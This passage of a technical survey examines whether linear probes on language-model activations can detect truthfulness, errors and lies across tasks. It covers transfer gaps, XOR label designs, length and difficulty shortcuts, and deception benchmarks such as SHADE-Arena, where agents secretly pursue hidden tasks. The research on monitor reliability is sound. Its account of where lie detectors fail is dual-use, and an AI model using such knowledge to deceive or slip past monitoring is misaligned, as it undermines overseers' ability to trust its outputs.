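For sycophantic lying, the shared part looks small. In the equal-noise model, a score above 0.95 on sycophantic lying's own data implies a separation of at least 2.3, so a transfer score of 0.62 implies a cosine of at most about 0.19 between sycophantic lying and the factual types. Most of the joint probe's success on sycophancy must therefore come from the sycophantic examples in its training data.

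Results from another set of lies in the same model also favour partial sharing. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on six datasets, including insider trading, instructed deception and false denials of hazardous knowledge. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the one left out. More varied training data thus recovered almost half of the loss, which we wouldn't expect if the directions were unrelated.

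Al Zami and colleagues also report a case where pooling lowered performance. They computed directions without labelled lies, from the difference between the model's activations when it played deceptive and honest characters. A direction based on all ten families of role-play questions averaged 0.881 across five lie-detection datasets, against 0.911 for the best single family. They contrast this with the joint probe's success in Ying and colleagues' study. The comparison is loose because the families differ in the questions asked, not in the kind of truth, and because 0.911 is the highest of ten scores. Some of the new questions also led honest characters to say truthfully that they didn't know, which accounted for most of the drop in the score for false denials of knowledge.

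The hypothesis is hard to refute because almost any table of transfer scores can be described as a spectrum. Whenever the angles between tasks' directions are unequal, some directions will look more general than others. It would count against the hypothesis if removing the shared directions reduced every domain's own probe to chance, since that would mean there are no domain-specific directions, or if directions found without data from a domain never worked on that domain, since that would mean there are no general ones.

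A useful control would be to split one dataset at random, treat the halves as two domains and run both erasure methods on them. Any "specific" directions found would be artefacts, since both halves come from the same domain. This control matters most for the claim that directions exist at many intermediate levels of generality, because that claim rests largely on the erasure experiments.

### Why this study found almost no gap

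The joint probe matched the best individual probes, but when Azizian and colleagues studied models' own answers to questions, their pooled probe fell slightly short. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference. Azizian and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters, but Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern of transfer in Llama 8B.

Task difficulty is a better candidate explanation for the missing gap. Most of the truth statements are simple and widely known, and probes separated true from false almost perfectly. When classes are that far apart, the equal-noise model predicts almost no gap even if the tasks' directions are perpendicular. The missing gap is therefore weak evidence for a shared direction, and the high transfer scores are much stronger evidence.

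*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that transfer can fail quickly as statements get harder. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the drop. Unfamiliar facts are an unlikely cause for the city statements, because they all draw on the same kind of knowledge.

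The two studies also probed different properties, mainly the truth of supplied statements in one and the correctness of the model's own answers in the other. When a model confidently gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false, its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong. Such cases lower the task-specific scores, which can make a gap easier to see.

The joint probe doesn't seem to have trouble with text merely because the model generated it. It did well on the sycophantic answers and the deception tests, which used the model's own responses. But in those cases the model was departing from an earlier answer or pursuing a goal set by the prompt, and either may be easier to detect than an honest mistake.

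Ying and colleagues chose their layer, type of probe and regularisation strength by how well probes transferred, which may have narrowed the gap a little. Researchers could separate the effect of difficulty from that of the property probed by training probes on both supplied answers and the model's own answers to the same set of easy and hard questions.

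## The view that a linear probe is too weak to read the shared signal

A linear general probe uses one direction for all its tasks. If the right way to read an activation depends on the task, the probe can do worse than task-specific probes no matter how much data it has. A probe with more capacity could apply one rule to trivia and another to arithmetic. On this view, the gap reflects a limit of the linear probe, and a general probe with more capacity would match the task-specific ones.

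### A pooled dataset that no line separates

Suppose two numbers in the activations matter. The first, *x*, is +1 for trivia and −1 for arithmetic. The second, *y*, is +1 for correct trivia answers and wrong arithmetic answers, and −1 for the rest.

| Example | *x* | *y* | Score from a small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trivia | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong trivia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct arithmetic | −1 | −1 | +1 |
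| Wrong arithmetic | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each task is easy on its own, since *y* perfectly separates correct from wrong trivia answers and −*y* does the same for arithmetic. A linear probe for both tasks scores each example as *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b*. The scores of the two correct examples add up to 2*b*, and so do those of the two wrong ones, so the probe can't give both correct examples a positive score and both wrong ones a negative score.

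The label in the last column of the table depends on whether *x* and *y* match, and neither feature predicts it alone. This pattern is called XOR, or exclusive or. A neural network with two hidden units can compute it. One unit computes *x* + *y* and the other −*x* − *y*, and each replaces negative values with zero. Adding the two outputs and subtracting 1 gives the label. A gated mixture that uses *x* to send each example to a linear probe for its task would also work.

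Extra capacity helps here because *x* reveals the task. Without such a signal it may not help at all. In the equal-noise model with two tasks, let *a* = (*D*/2)*u*₁ᵀ*h* and *b* = (*D*/2)*u*₂ᵀ*h* for an activation *h*. The odds that *h* is a positive example are then

$$\frac{e^{a}+e^{b}}{e^{-a}+e^{-b}}=e^{a+b}$$

These odds depend only on the projection of *h* on *u*₁ + *u*₂, which is the linear general probe's direction. No probe of any capacity can rank the pooled examples better than this linear probe.

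Now suppose the midpoints of the two tasks are 6 standard deviations apart along a third axis. A probe can then identify the task 99.9% of the time. With *D* = 3 and perpendicular directions, the linear general probe still scores 0.93, but a gated probe matches the task-specific probes at about 0.98. A probe can probably identify the task from real activations too, since most of Azizian and colleagues' datasets formed separate clusters.

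The gated probe closes the gap in this case even though the two tasks share no direction. Like Azizian and colleagues' mixture of probes, it can't close it for a task it wasn't trained on.

### A board game with the wrong labels

Researchers once mistook an XOR of this kind for a non-linear representation. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves played so far. Probes were used to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, non-linear probes were 98.7% accurate, but linear probes were only 75.0% accurate.

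In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, so a black disc's label switched with every move. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also changed the model's moves as intended, about as reliably as the earlier edits based on non-linear probes.

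A disc's colour is an XOR of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move. The non-linear probe could work out the colour from those two facts, although the model had no linear representation of colour. Likewise, when a neural probe beats a linear one on pooled tasks, the labels may fit the researcher's description of the property better than they fit the model's representation of it. In the earlier deception examples, for instance, "true" and "what the context calls for" were two different labels for the same text.

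### Labels that answer length cannot predict

Bhandari and colleagues consider three hypotheses for why truth probes transfer poorly:

1. The labels are confounded, so probes learn shortcuts such as answer length.
2. The probes are too simple.
3. The model has no general signal for whether its answers are correct.

To test them, they sampled answers from three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B), 32 for each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions. They then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes on the activations at that word. The label is whether the added word correctly describes the answer.

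| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
| Correct | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

The four classes are equally common in the training data, so neither the added word by itself nor the length, style or subject of an answer can predict the label. Even if short answers are correct more often than long ones, half of them still have the label "agrees".

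However, this design is also an XOR. The examples ending in "True" and those ending in "False" are like two tasks with opposite signs, and the added word shows which task applies. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the word with the answer and represented the result. A neural probe can make the comparison itself by combining the added word with anything that predicts correctness, including a shortcut.

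For example, suppose half the answers are short, and 70% of short answers but only 30% of long ones are correct. A neural probe can then be right 70% of the time by predicting "agrees" only for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False". Any linear probe that uses only length and the added word has an AUROC of 0.5. The labelling therefore prevents linear probes, but not neural ones, from using answer-only shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural probes may be computing an XOR and could still be vulnerable to confounders.

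### Neural and linear probes on unseen questions

The neural probes have three hidden layers, with 256, 64 and 32 units. The linear baseline in the table is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds Fisher's discriminant and was the best linear probe on TriviaQA for all three models. The third row for each model shows a neural probe with conventional labels, correct or wrong, trained on the last token of the answer with no added word. All the probes were trained only on TriviaQA.

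| Model | Probe and labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Neural, agreement | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| | LDA, agreement | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.558 |
| | Neural, correctness | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Neural, agreement | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| | LDA, agreement | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.661 |
| | Neural, correctness | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Neural, agreement | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
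| | LDA, agreement | 0.632 | 0.643 | 0.595 |
| | Neural, correctness | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

With agreement labels, the neural probe beats LDA on TriviaQA in every model and in five of the six transfer tests. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction captures much but not all of the transferable signal, and that the third hypothesis is wrong.

The LDA scores are the better evidence against the third hypothesis, because a simple mix of answer length and the added word can't explain them. All six of LDA's transfer scores are significantly above chance. But they come from factual question sets that resemble TriviaQA, so they fit the milder view that each kind of skill has its own signal.

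The evidence that simple probes limit transfer is weaker. The neural probe's advantage over LDA averages 0.075 on TriviaQA but 0.041 on the unseen datasets, so more capacity helped more on the training task. In Qwen, the simplest probe, the difference of class averages, transferred best to PopQA. It scored 0.672, against 0.573 for the neural probe, although it scored only 0.541 on TriviaQA validation data.

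PopQA is also a messy test. Its questions are about obscure people and things, often with ambiguous names, and the models sometimes replied with a question about which one was meant. The automatic scoring counted these replies as wrong. They made up 21.7% of Llama's responses and 15.6% of Qwen's, but at most 1.35% of any model's responses on TriviaQA.

### Agreement labels against conventional ones

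The comparison with conventional labels seems to support the first hypothesis. In Gemma and Llama, the probe trained on correctness did better on TriviaQA, but the one trained on agreement did better on both unseen datasets. We would expect this if conventional labels let a probe exploit shortcuts that work only on TriviaQA.

But the two probes also read different tokens, and Bhandari and colleagues note that this leaves the effect of the labels unclear. Placing "True" after an answer may cause the model to evaluate that answer, which would give the probe a better signal. This could explain why agreement labels improved the TriviaQA score in Qwen by 0.117. Removing shortcuts should lower that score or leave it unchanged.

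Another test suggests that the added word matters. Bhandari and colleagues took the neural probes trained at the added word and applied them to the end of answers with no word added. Gemma's probe still scored 0.703, but those for Llama and Qwen did no better than chance. Training probes on conventional labels at the added word would separate the two effects.

### How many dimensions transfer needs

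If the shared signal lay along one direction, a probe might need only a small part of the activation space. Bhandari and colleagues tested this in Gemma by keeping only the *k* directions along which the TriviaQA activations were largest and retraining the neural probe.

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
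| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not above chance |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.604 | Not above chance |

With 16 directions, the probe keeps about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and HaluEval but loses all of it on PopQA. A researcher who tested the probe only on TriviaQA could therefore discard most of what it needs for PopQA without noticing.

The result doesn't show that the PopQA signal has hundreds of dimensions. A signal along a single direction would produce the same pattern if that direction were a mixture of a few hundred of the directions in the table, because keeping only 16 of them would remove most of the signal. The choice of directions also matters a great deal, since activations can be large along a direction for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *The Confidence Manifold*, keeping just five directions improved transfer from TruthfulQA,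 but those were the five most closely associated with the labels.

### Poor covariance estimates

A linear probe can also do badly because its direction is hard to estimate. LDA uses the direction *Σ*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀), where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the class averages and *Σ* is the covariance of the activations within each class. With 4,096 dimensions, *Σ* has about 8.4 million separate entries. In a small dataset, some directions look much less noisy than they are, and inverting *Σ* gives them too much weight. Shrinkage reduces the error by pulling the estimate of *Σ* towards a simpler matrix.

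Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that much of the apparent need for complex probes comes from this problem. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and three datasets of supplied text that pair factual responses with hallucinated ones. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of class averages | 0.834 |
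| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

Shrinkage LDA closes about 73% of the gap between the first and third rows. All three probes are linear, although Bhandari and colleagues describe this as closing most of the gap between linear and non-linear probes. The 73% is therefore the share of the gap between two linear probes that comes from ignoring or misestimating the covariance.

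The last row is better evidence that a probe doesn't need more capacity. The neural network was within 0.002 of logistic regression for every model and dataset. Lee and colleagues also found that 12 designs more elaborate than logistic regression did no better, but several discarded most of the activation. One kept only 12 numbers describing how the activation's length changed from layer to layer.

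They also report that detection fell to chance once they removed the difference between the class averages. Like LEACE, this leaves a linear probe little to learn from, whatever else the activations contain. Running a neural probe on the same modified activations would show whether any non-linear signal remained.

Bhandari and colleagues answer the covariance argument by training LDA on far more data. With 20,000 examples in Llama's 3,072 dimensions, noise that is equal in every direction would appear, by chance, to vary about fivefold across directions. With their full set of 1.22 million examples, it would appear to vary by only about 10% either way. Using the full set raised LDA's TriviaQA score by 0.054 in Llama and 0.033 in Qwen, which closed 41% and 25% of the gap to the neural probe. Adding shrinkage changed the score by at most 0.010.

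Estimation error therefore explains only part of the gap. The XOR in the agreement labels can explain the rest. Lee and colleagues used conventional labels, which have no built-in XOR, and found no advantage for neural probes. The two studies also used different text, since Lee and colleagues supplied the responses while Bhandari and colleagues used the models' own answers. In a small pilot, a direction that Lee and colleagues derived from supplied TruthfulQA answers scored only 0.477 on model-generated answers.

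Neither experiment tests a general probe. In the two-task example at the start of this section, a linear probe classifies each task perfectly and fails only when the tasks are pooled. Lee and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since they compared neural and linear probes on one dataset at a time. The directions for their three datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between the directions for two halves of TruthfulQA split by subject. Pooling the three datasets could make a linear probe much less accurate, even though it does as well as a neural probe on each one.

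### Reading more layers and tokens

A probe can also improve by using activations from more tokens. If one task's signal is clearest at the last token and another's is spread over the whole text, a general probe restricted to one position will do worse on one of them. An attention probe avoids this restriction by using every token. It computes a weight for each token from that token's activation and position, applies a linear readout to each activation, and sums the weighted results. It can have several heads, each with its own weights.

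EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared attention probes with simpler ones on two collections of classification tasks. Probes trained on the average activation usually beat last-token probes in one collection and lost to them in the other. Attention probes mostly did about as well as whichever simple probe was better for the dataset. They generally worked better with eight heads than with one.

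*Telling FIBS* compares four general probes trained on a much larger pool of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Each transcript is labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to believe is false. A linear probe and a small neural network read one token near the end, with a separate probe at each of six layers. The other two read the entire last user and assistant turns at all six layers together. One of these, EFC, classifies the mean and covariance of the activations across tokens. The other, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

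The first three columns show scores on new examples from the training families. The last column shows scores on SHADE-Arena, a simulated setting in which some agents secretly pursue a second task.

| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | 0.956 | 0.982 | 0.917 | 0.94 |
| EFC | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
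| Axial | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

Replacing the linear probe with a neural network raises the score on the training families by 0.031 in Qwen and 0.013 in Nemotron. It lowers the score slightly in Kimi, although different training settings raise the network's score there to 0.946. Gains like those in Qwen and Nemotron could account for a typical pooling gap, but a neural network might also beat a linear probe when both are trained on a single family. Training both kinds of probe on each family separately would show how much of the gain comes from pooling.

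Reading more tokens and combining the layers helps more than adding parameters. For Qwen, EFC scores 0.041 higher than the set of six neural networks with about half the parameters (3.2 million versus 6.3 million). The extra tokens probably help more than combining the layers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, averaging probes from five layers gained only 0.002 over the best single layer, although they used short responses, which is a very different setting.

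These advantages mostly shrink on SHADE-Arena, where the four probes score within 0.05 of one another on the larger models, apart from Kimi K3. *Telling FIBS* tests whether Kimi is an exception because its transcripts keep the model's earlier reasoning. This is unlikely to be the cause, because keeping that reasoning in Nemotron's transcripts didn't give the multi-token probes a similar lead.

More training data also helped on SHADE-Arena, where scores for the largest model in each family kept rising from 3,000 examples to about 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. A gap measured with a small training set may therefore partly reflect a lack of data, whether the probe is simple or complex.

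### What a stronger probe can learn by itself

A probe with enough capacity and data can learn a task that the model doesn't represent in any useful form. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that every occurrence of "dog" might count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

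| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task but 21.6 points better on random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Extra capacity can still help, however. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned both kinds of probe for selectivity, the best neural probe was 92.8% accurate at finding which word each word depends on, compared with 91.0% for the best simple probe. They conclude that the simpler probe can't read some information about sentence structure.

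Researchers could try a similar control on general probes by reversing the labels in a random half of the tasks, then retraining and retesting. In the equal-noise model with six tasks and *D* = 3, a linear general probe scores 0.81 both before and after the reversal if the tasks' directions are perpendicular. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, its score falls from 0.95 to 0.73 because the shared part of the directions cancels. A flexible probe that can recognise each task scores about 0.98 in all four cases. Its high score is not evidence that the tasks share a signal, because the probe scores just as high when they don't.

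Researchers can use description length to compare flexible probes without fixing their capacity in advance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the right label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a label with probability 0.5 needs 1 bit and one with probability 0.99 needs about 0.01 bits.

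The total number of bits must also account for the probe itself. One method, online coding, trains the probe on a small first portion of the data, uses it to send the next portion, then retrains it on everything sent so far and repeats. A probe that learns the rule from few examples needs fewer bits to send the later ones. Another method, variational coding, directly counts the information in the probe's weights and removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they add.

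Voita and Titov applied online and variational coding to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, a neural probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But with online coding, the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Variational coding kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real task, and 214 and 137 for the random one.

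The same measure could test whether a flexible general probe has learned a rule common to its tasks or only a separate rule for each. A probe that uses a common rule has to learn it only once, so sending all the tasks' labels with that probe should take fewer bits than using a separate probe for each task. If the probe has only learned separate rules, it should take about as many bits as the separate probes. Using fewer bits would not show whether the common rule is a shortcut.

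## The view that task-specific scores are inflated by shortcuts

The gap between general and task-specific probes can arise because the general probe does badly or because the task-specific probe does too well. For example, if wrong answers tend to be long in trivia and short in arithmetic, a probe trained on either task alone can raise its score by detecting length. A general probe can't, because no single weight on length works for both tasks. On this view, part of the gap comes from shortcuts that only the task-specific probes can use, and that part isn't evidence that the model represents correctness separately for each task.

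The earlier example of city statements had the same structure, with a truth signal combined with an association signal. But many shortcuts are visible in the text or the question, so researchers can measure them without the model and remove them from the data.

### A gap that balancing removes

Suppose trivia and arithmetic share a truth signal that separates correct from wrong answers by 2 standard deviations, and the activations also encode whether an answer is short or long. Half the answers in each task are correct. In trivia, 80% of correct answers are short and 80% of wrong ones are long. In arithmetic, 80% of correct answers are long and 80% of wrong ones are short.

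Length alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.80 in each task. A task-specific probe combines length with the truth signal and scores 0.956. Length doesn't predict the label in the pooled data, so the general probe uses only the truth signal and scores 0.921. The gap is 0.035, even though all the tasks have the same single truth signal.

If we discard examples until short and long answers are equally common among the correct and the wrong answers in each task, the retrained task-specific probes score 0.921 and the gap disappears. Retraining is necessary because the old task-specific probes still use length, so they would score only 0.876 on the balanced data, which is worse than the general probe.

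A shortcut creates a gap only if it differs between tasks. If short answers were more often correct in both tasks, the general probe would use length too. Both kinds of probe would score 0.956, and there would be no gap even though both scores were inflated.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Balancing requires a researcher to know which shortcut to balance. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general check, which compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as the words in a statement. The ceiling is the best score it can reach from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

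$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies properly, a model must infer how much the true effect varies between them, which isn't given in the input. Garg trained probes to predict a quantity that depends on this hidden variation and scored them by R², the share of the target's variance that a probe explains. Garg calculated the floor from the studies' sampling variances, which are in the input.

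| Test data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Dominated by sampling noise | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

When the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the ceiling fell too, because the noisier data contain less information about the hidden variation. The probe still recovered about 80% of the headroom, so the lower score need not mean that the model's representation got worse. For the same reason, a general probe that scores lower on one task than on another may not fit the first task any worse.

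*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a related method that trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activations, then takes the difference in their scores. In Garg's experiment, this difference fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the noisier data, which again makes the representation look worse. The difference divided by the headroom was 0.95 in both cases.

### Applying the formula to a gap

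The length example shows how the choice of floor affects the comparison between a general and a task-specific probe. The table uses AUROC and a ceiling of 1.

| Measure | Task-specific | General | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw AUROC | 0.956 | 0.921 | 0.035 |
| Normalised, with a floor of 0.80 for both | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Normalised, with floors of 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
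| AUROC after adding length to both | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0 |
| AUROC after balancing and retraining | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0 |

Subtracting the same floor from both probes' scores makes the problem worse, because the floor cancels out of the difference and dividing by a headroom of 0.20 makes the gap five times as large.

In the third row, each probe's floor comes from its own training data. A linear classifier that sees only length scores 0.80 when trained on one task and 0.50 when trained on both. Measured from these floors, the general probe recovers a larger share of its headroom than the task-specific probe. This correctly suggests that the task-specific probe's lead came from length, but the two shares are fractions of different amounts of headroom, so their difference is hard to interpret. The floor also depends on the classifier. A flexible classifier could identify the task from the text,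 apply that task's length rule and score 0.80 on the pooled data too.

The fourth row adapts conditional probing. For each task, the researcher fits a small classifier to labelled examples, with only the general probe's score and the answer's length as inputs. If this classifier closes the gap, length explains it. If the gap remains, the task-specific probe is using something else, which could be another shortcut or a part of the truth signal specific to that task.

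### Truth probes against wording alone

Garg also calculated floors for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used to study truth, using classifiers given only short sequences of words and letters from each statement. These classifiers were 97–99% accurate on the two datasets of number comparisons, so a task-specific probe's high score there shows little about the model. They were 45–65% accurate on the other nine datasets, where guessing would be about 50% accurate.

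To measure transfer, Garg trained the text classifiers on one set of statements and tested them on another. The table compares their accuracy with that of the published probes for LLaMA-2.

| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
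| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence for a shared signal, because the wording that predicts truth in the training data does not predict it in the test data. The last row is a reason for more caution about the reversal that Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13B model. A classifier with no access to the model also reverses completely on these datasets, so the 13B probe may have learned only the wording. The 70B probe does much better than it would if it relied on wording alone.

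Garg's text classifiers can't detect shortcuts that rely on associations the language model learned in pretraining, such as the frequent pairing of Paris and France. When these classifiers score near chance, that rules out simple cues in the wording but not such associations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, sentence embeddings from another trained model, to predict which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes for Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate on the capability being tested, compared with about 62% for both the embeddings and a classifier based on word sequences.

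Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, studied probes for grammar and found that a probe could identify the next word 62% of the time from a single word's activation in BERT, an early language model. A grammar probe might therefore work out the answer from neighbouring words, even if the model represents no grammatical structure. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any baseline can rule this out, because activations that beat the baseline may just contain a more useful summary of the text. The same objection applies to probes for truth, although it is harder to see how a summary of number comparisons would help with Spanish vocabulary.

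Text classifiers, like probes, can lose accuracy when tested on a different dataset. Garg trained classifiers to predict a user's age and socioeconomic status from conversations written by language models. Classifiers trained and tested on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat were 93% accurate for age and 97% for socioeconomic status. Those trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 were 88% and 90% accurate on the Llama conversations. Differences in wording alone can therefore reduce accuracy by 5 to 7 points.

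### Answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how well the length of an answer predicts whether it is wrong, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions. Length had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. For Mistral, length averaged 0.693 and Eigenscore, a detector based on the model's internal activations, averaged 0.694. Eigenscore also had a correlation of 0.89 with length in Mistral.

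Longer answers were more often wrong in all three datasets, so a general probe could use length as well as a task-specific one could. Length should therefore inflate both kinds of score on these datasets and add little to the gap. It could widen the gap more when the pool also contains arithmetic or summaries, where the relation between length and error may be weaker or reversed.

Labelling methods can also create a length shortcut. Some researchers use ROUGE, which scores an answer by its overlap with a reference answer and so tends to mark long answers as wrong. For Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, a detector based on the model's confidence scored 0.852 with ROUGE labels but 0.584 when another language model judged the answers. Pooling datasets labelled in these two ways would create a shortcut that works only in some tasks. Azizian and colleagues used a language model as the judge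 throughout, so ROUGE labels can't explain their gap.

A simple check for a length shortcut is to measure performance separately for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 for its detector in every length quartile. AUROC fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of answers, but that group had only 31 examples.

### Question difficulty

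A probe can also predict whether an answer is correct by detecting the kind of question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama-3-8B's success rate on one set of factual questions varied widely by subject and was close to 0 or 1 for many subjects, so a probe could do well there by recognising the subject. It could also exploit the fact that yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones, or that some answer keys leave out valid answers.

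Seo and colleagues estimate the effect of such cues, subtract it from the detector's score, and treat the remainder as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This can understate a real signal. In the length example, the truth signal alone raises the AUROC by 0.421, from 0.5 to 0.921, but the subtraction would leave only 0.956 − 0.80 = 0.156.

Repeated attempts at the same problem separate its difficulty from the success of each attempt more cleanly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for AI agents, mostly on programming tasks. In one example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, its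 AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

The pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here *w* is the share of pairs, each made up of one failed and one successful attempt, in which both attempts come from the same task. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so *w* is 0.18. In the researchers' main data, *w* was below 0.001, so the pooled score depended almost entirely on pairs from different tasks. On about 80,000 attempts, a predictor based on failure rates scored 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks.

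Linear probes on two agents' activations during the first ten turns averaged about 0.51 within tasks, which is roughly chance. For one agent, a baseline using only three measures of length scored 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe on the pooled data, but it was also at chance within tasks. Predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour improved as attempts went on, reaching 0.65 within tasks after 20 turns in one dataset.

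In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found much the same in mathematics, using 128 problems with 256 answers each. A probe reading the activations after four generated tokens scored 0.849 on answers pooled across problems. On the 22 problems with enough variation in outcome, it scored 0.496 among answers to the same problem. Training a new probe after subtracting each problem's average activation raised this within-problem score to at most 0.556.

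These results mainly concern early activations, and a probe applied after the model has answered may detect more. But most question-answering datasets in probing studies have one answer per question, which makes *w* zero. A score on such a dataset can't show whether the probe detects errors or just hard questions. Orgad and colleagues' TriviaQA probe improved once the model had answered, but even that improvement might partly reflect a clearer signal of difficulty.

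Difficulty could contribute to the gap because what makes a question hard varies by task. An obscure name may be a sign of a hard trivia question, while a long chain of steps is a sign of a hard arithmetic problem. Difficulty can also hide a gap when researchers calculate one AUROC over all tasks, because the general probe then scores higher by recognising which tasks are easy, as in the earlier example of task identity as a shortcut.

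However, difficulty does not depend only on wording. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's success before it began to answer. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. The advantage was smaller on programming problems. The probes for two Qwen coding models scored 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the word-frequency classifier, and the probe for a third model scored slightly below that classifier.

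The activations therefore often contain information about the model's chance of success that simple text classifiers miss. If this information lies along different directions in different tasks, part of the gap reflects a real difference in how the model represents difficulty, rather than in how it represents the correctness of a particular answer.

### Lie detectors and compliance with instructions

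Lie detectors can rely on a different shortcut, the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. False answers came from these characters and true ones from a normal assistant, so the prompt alone revealed the label. The researchers then removed that cue by placing both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

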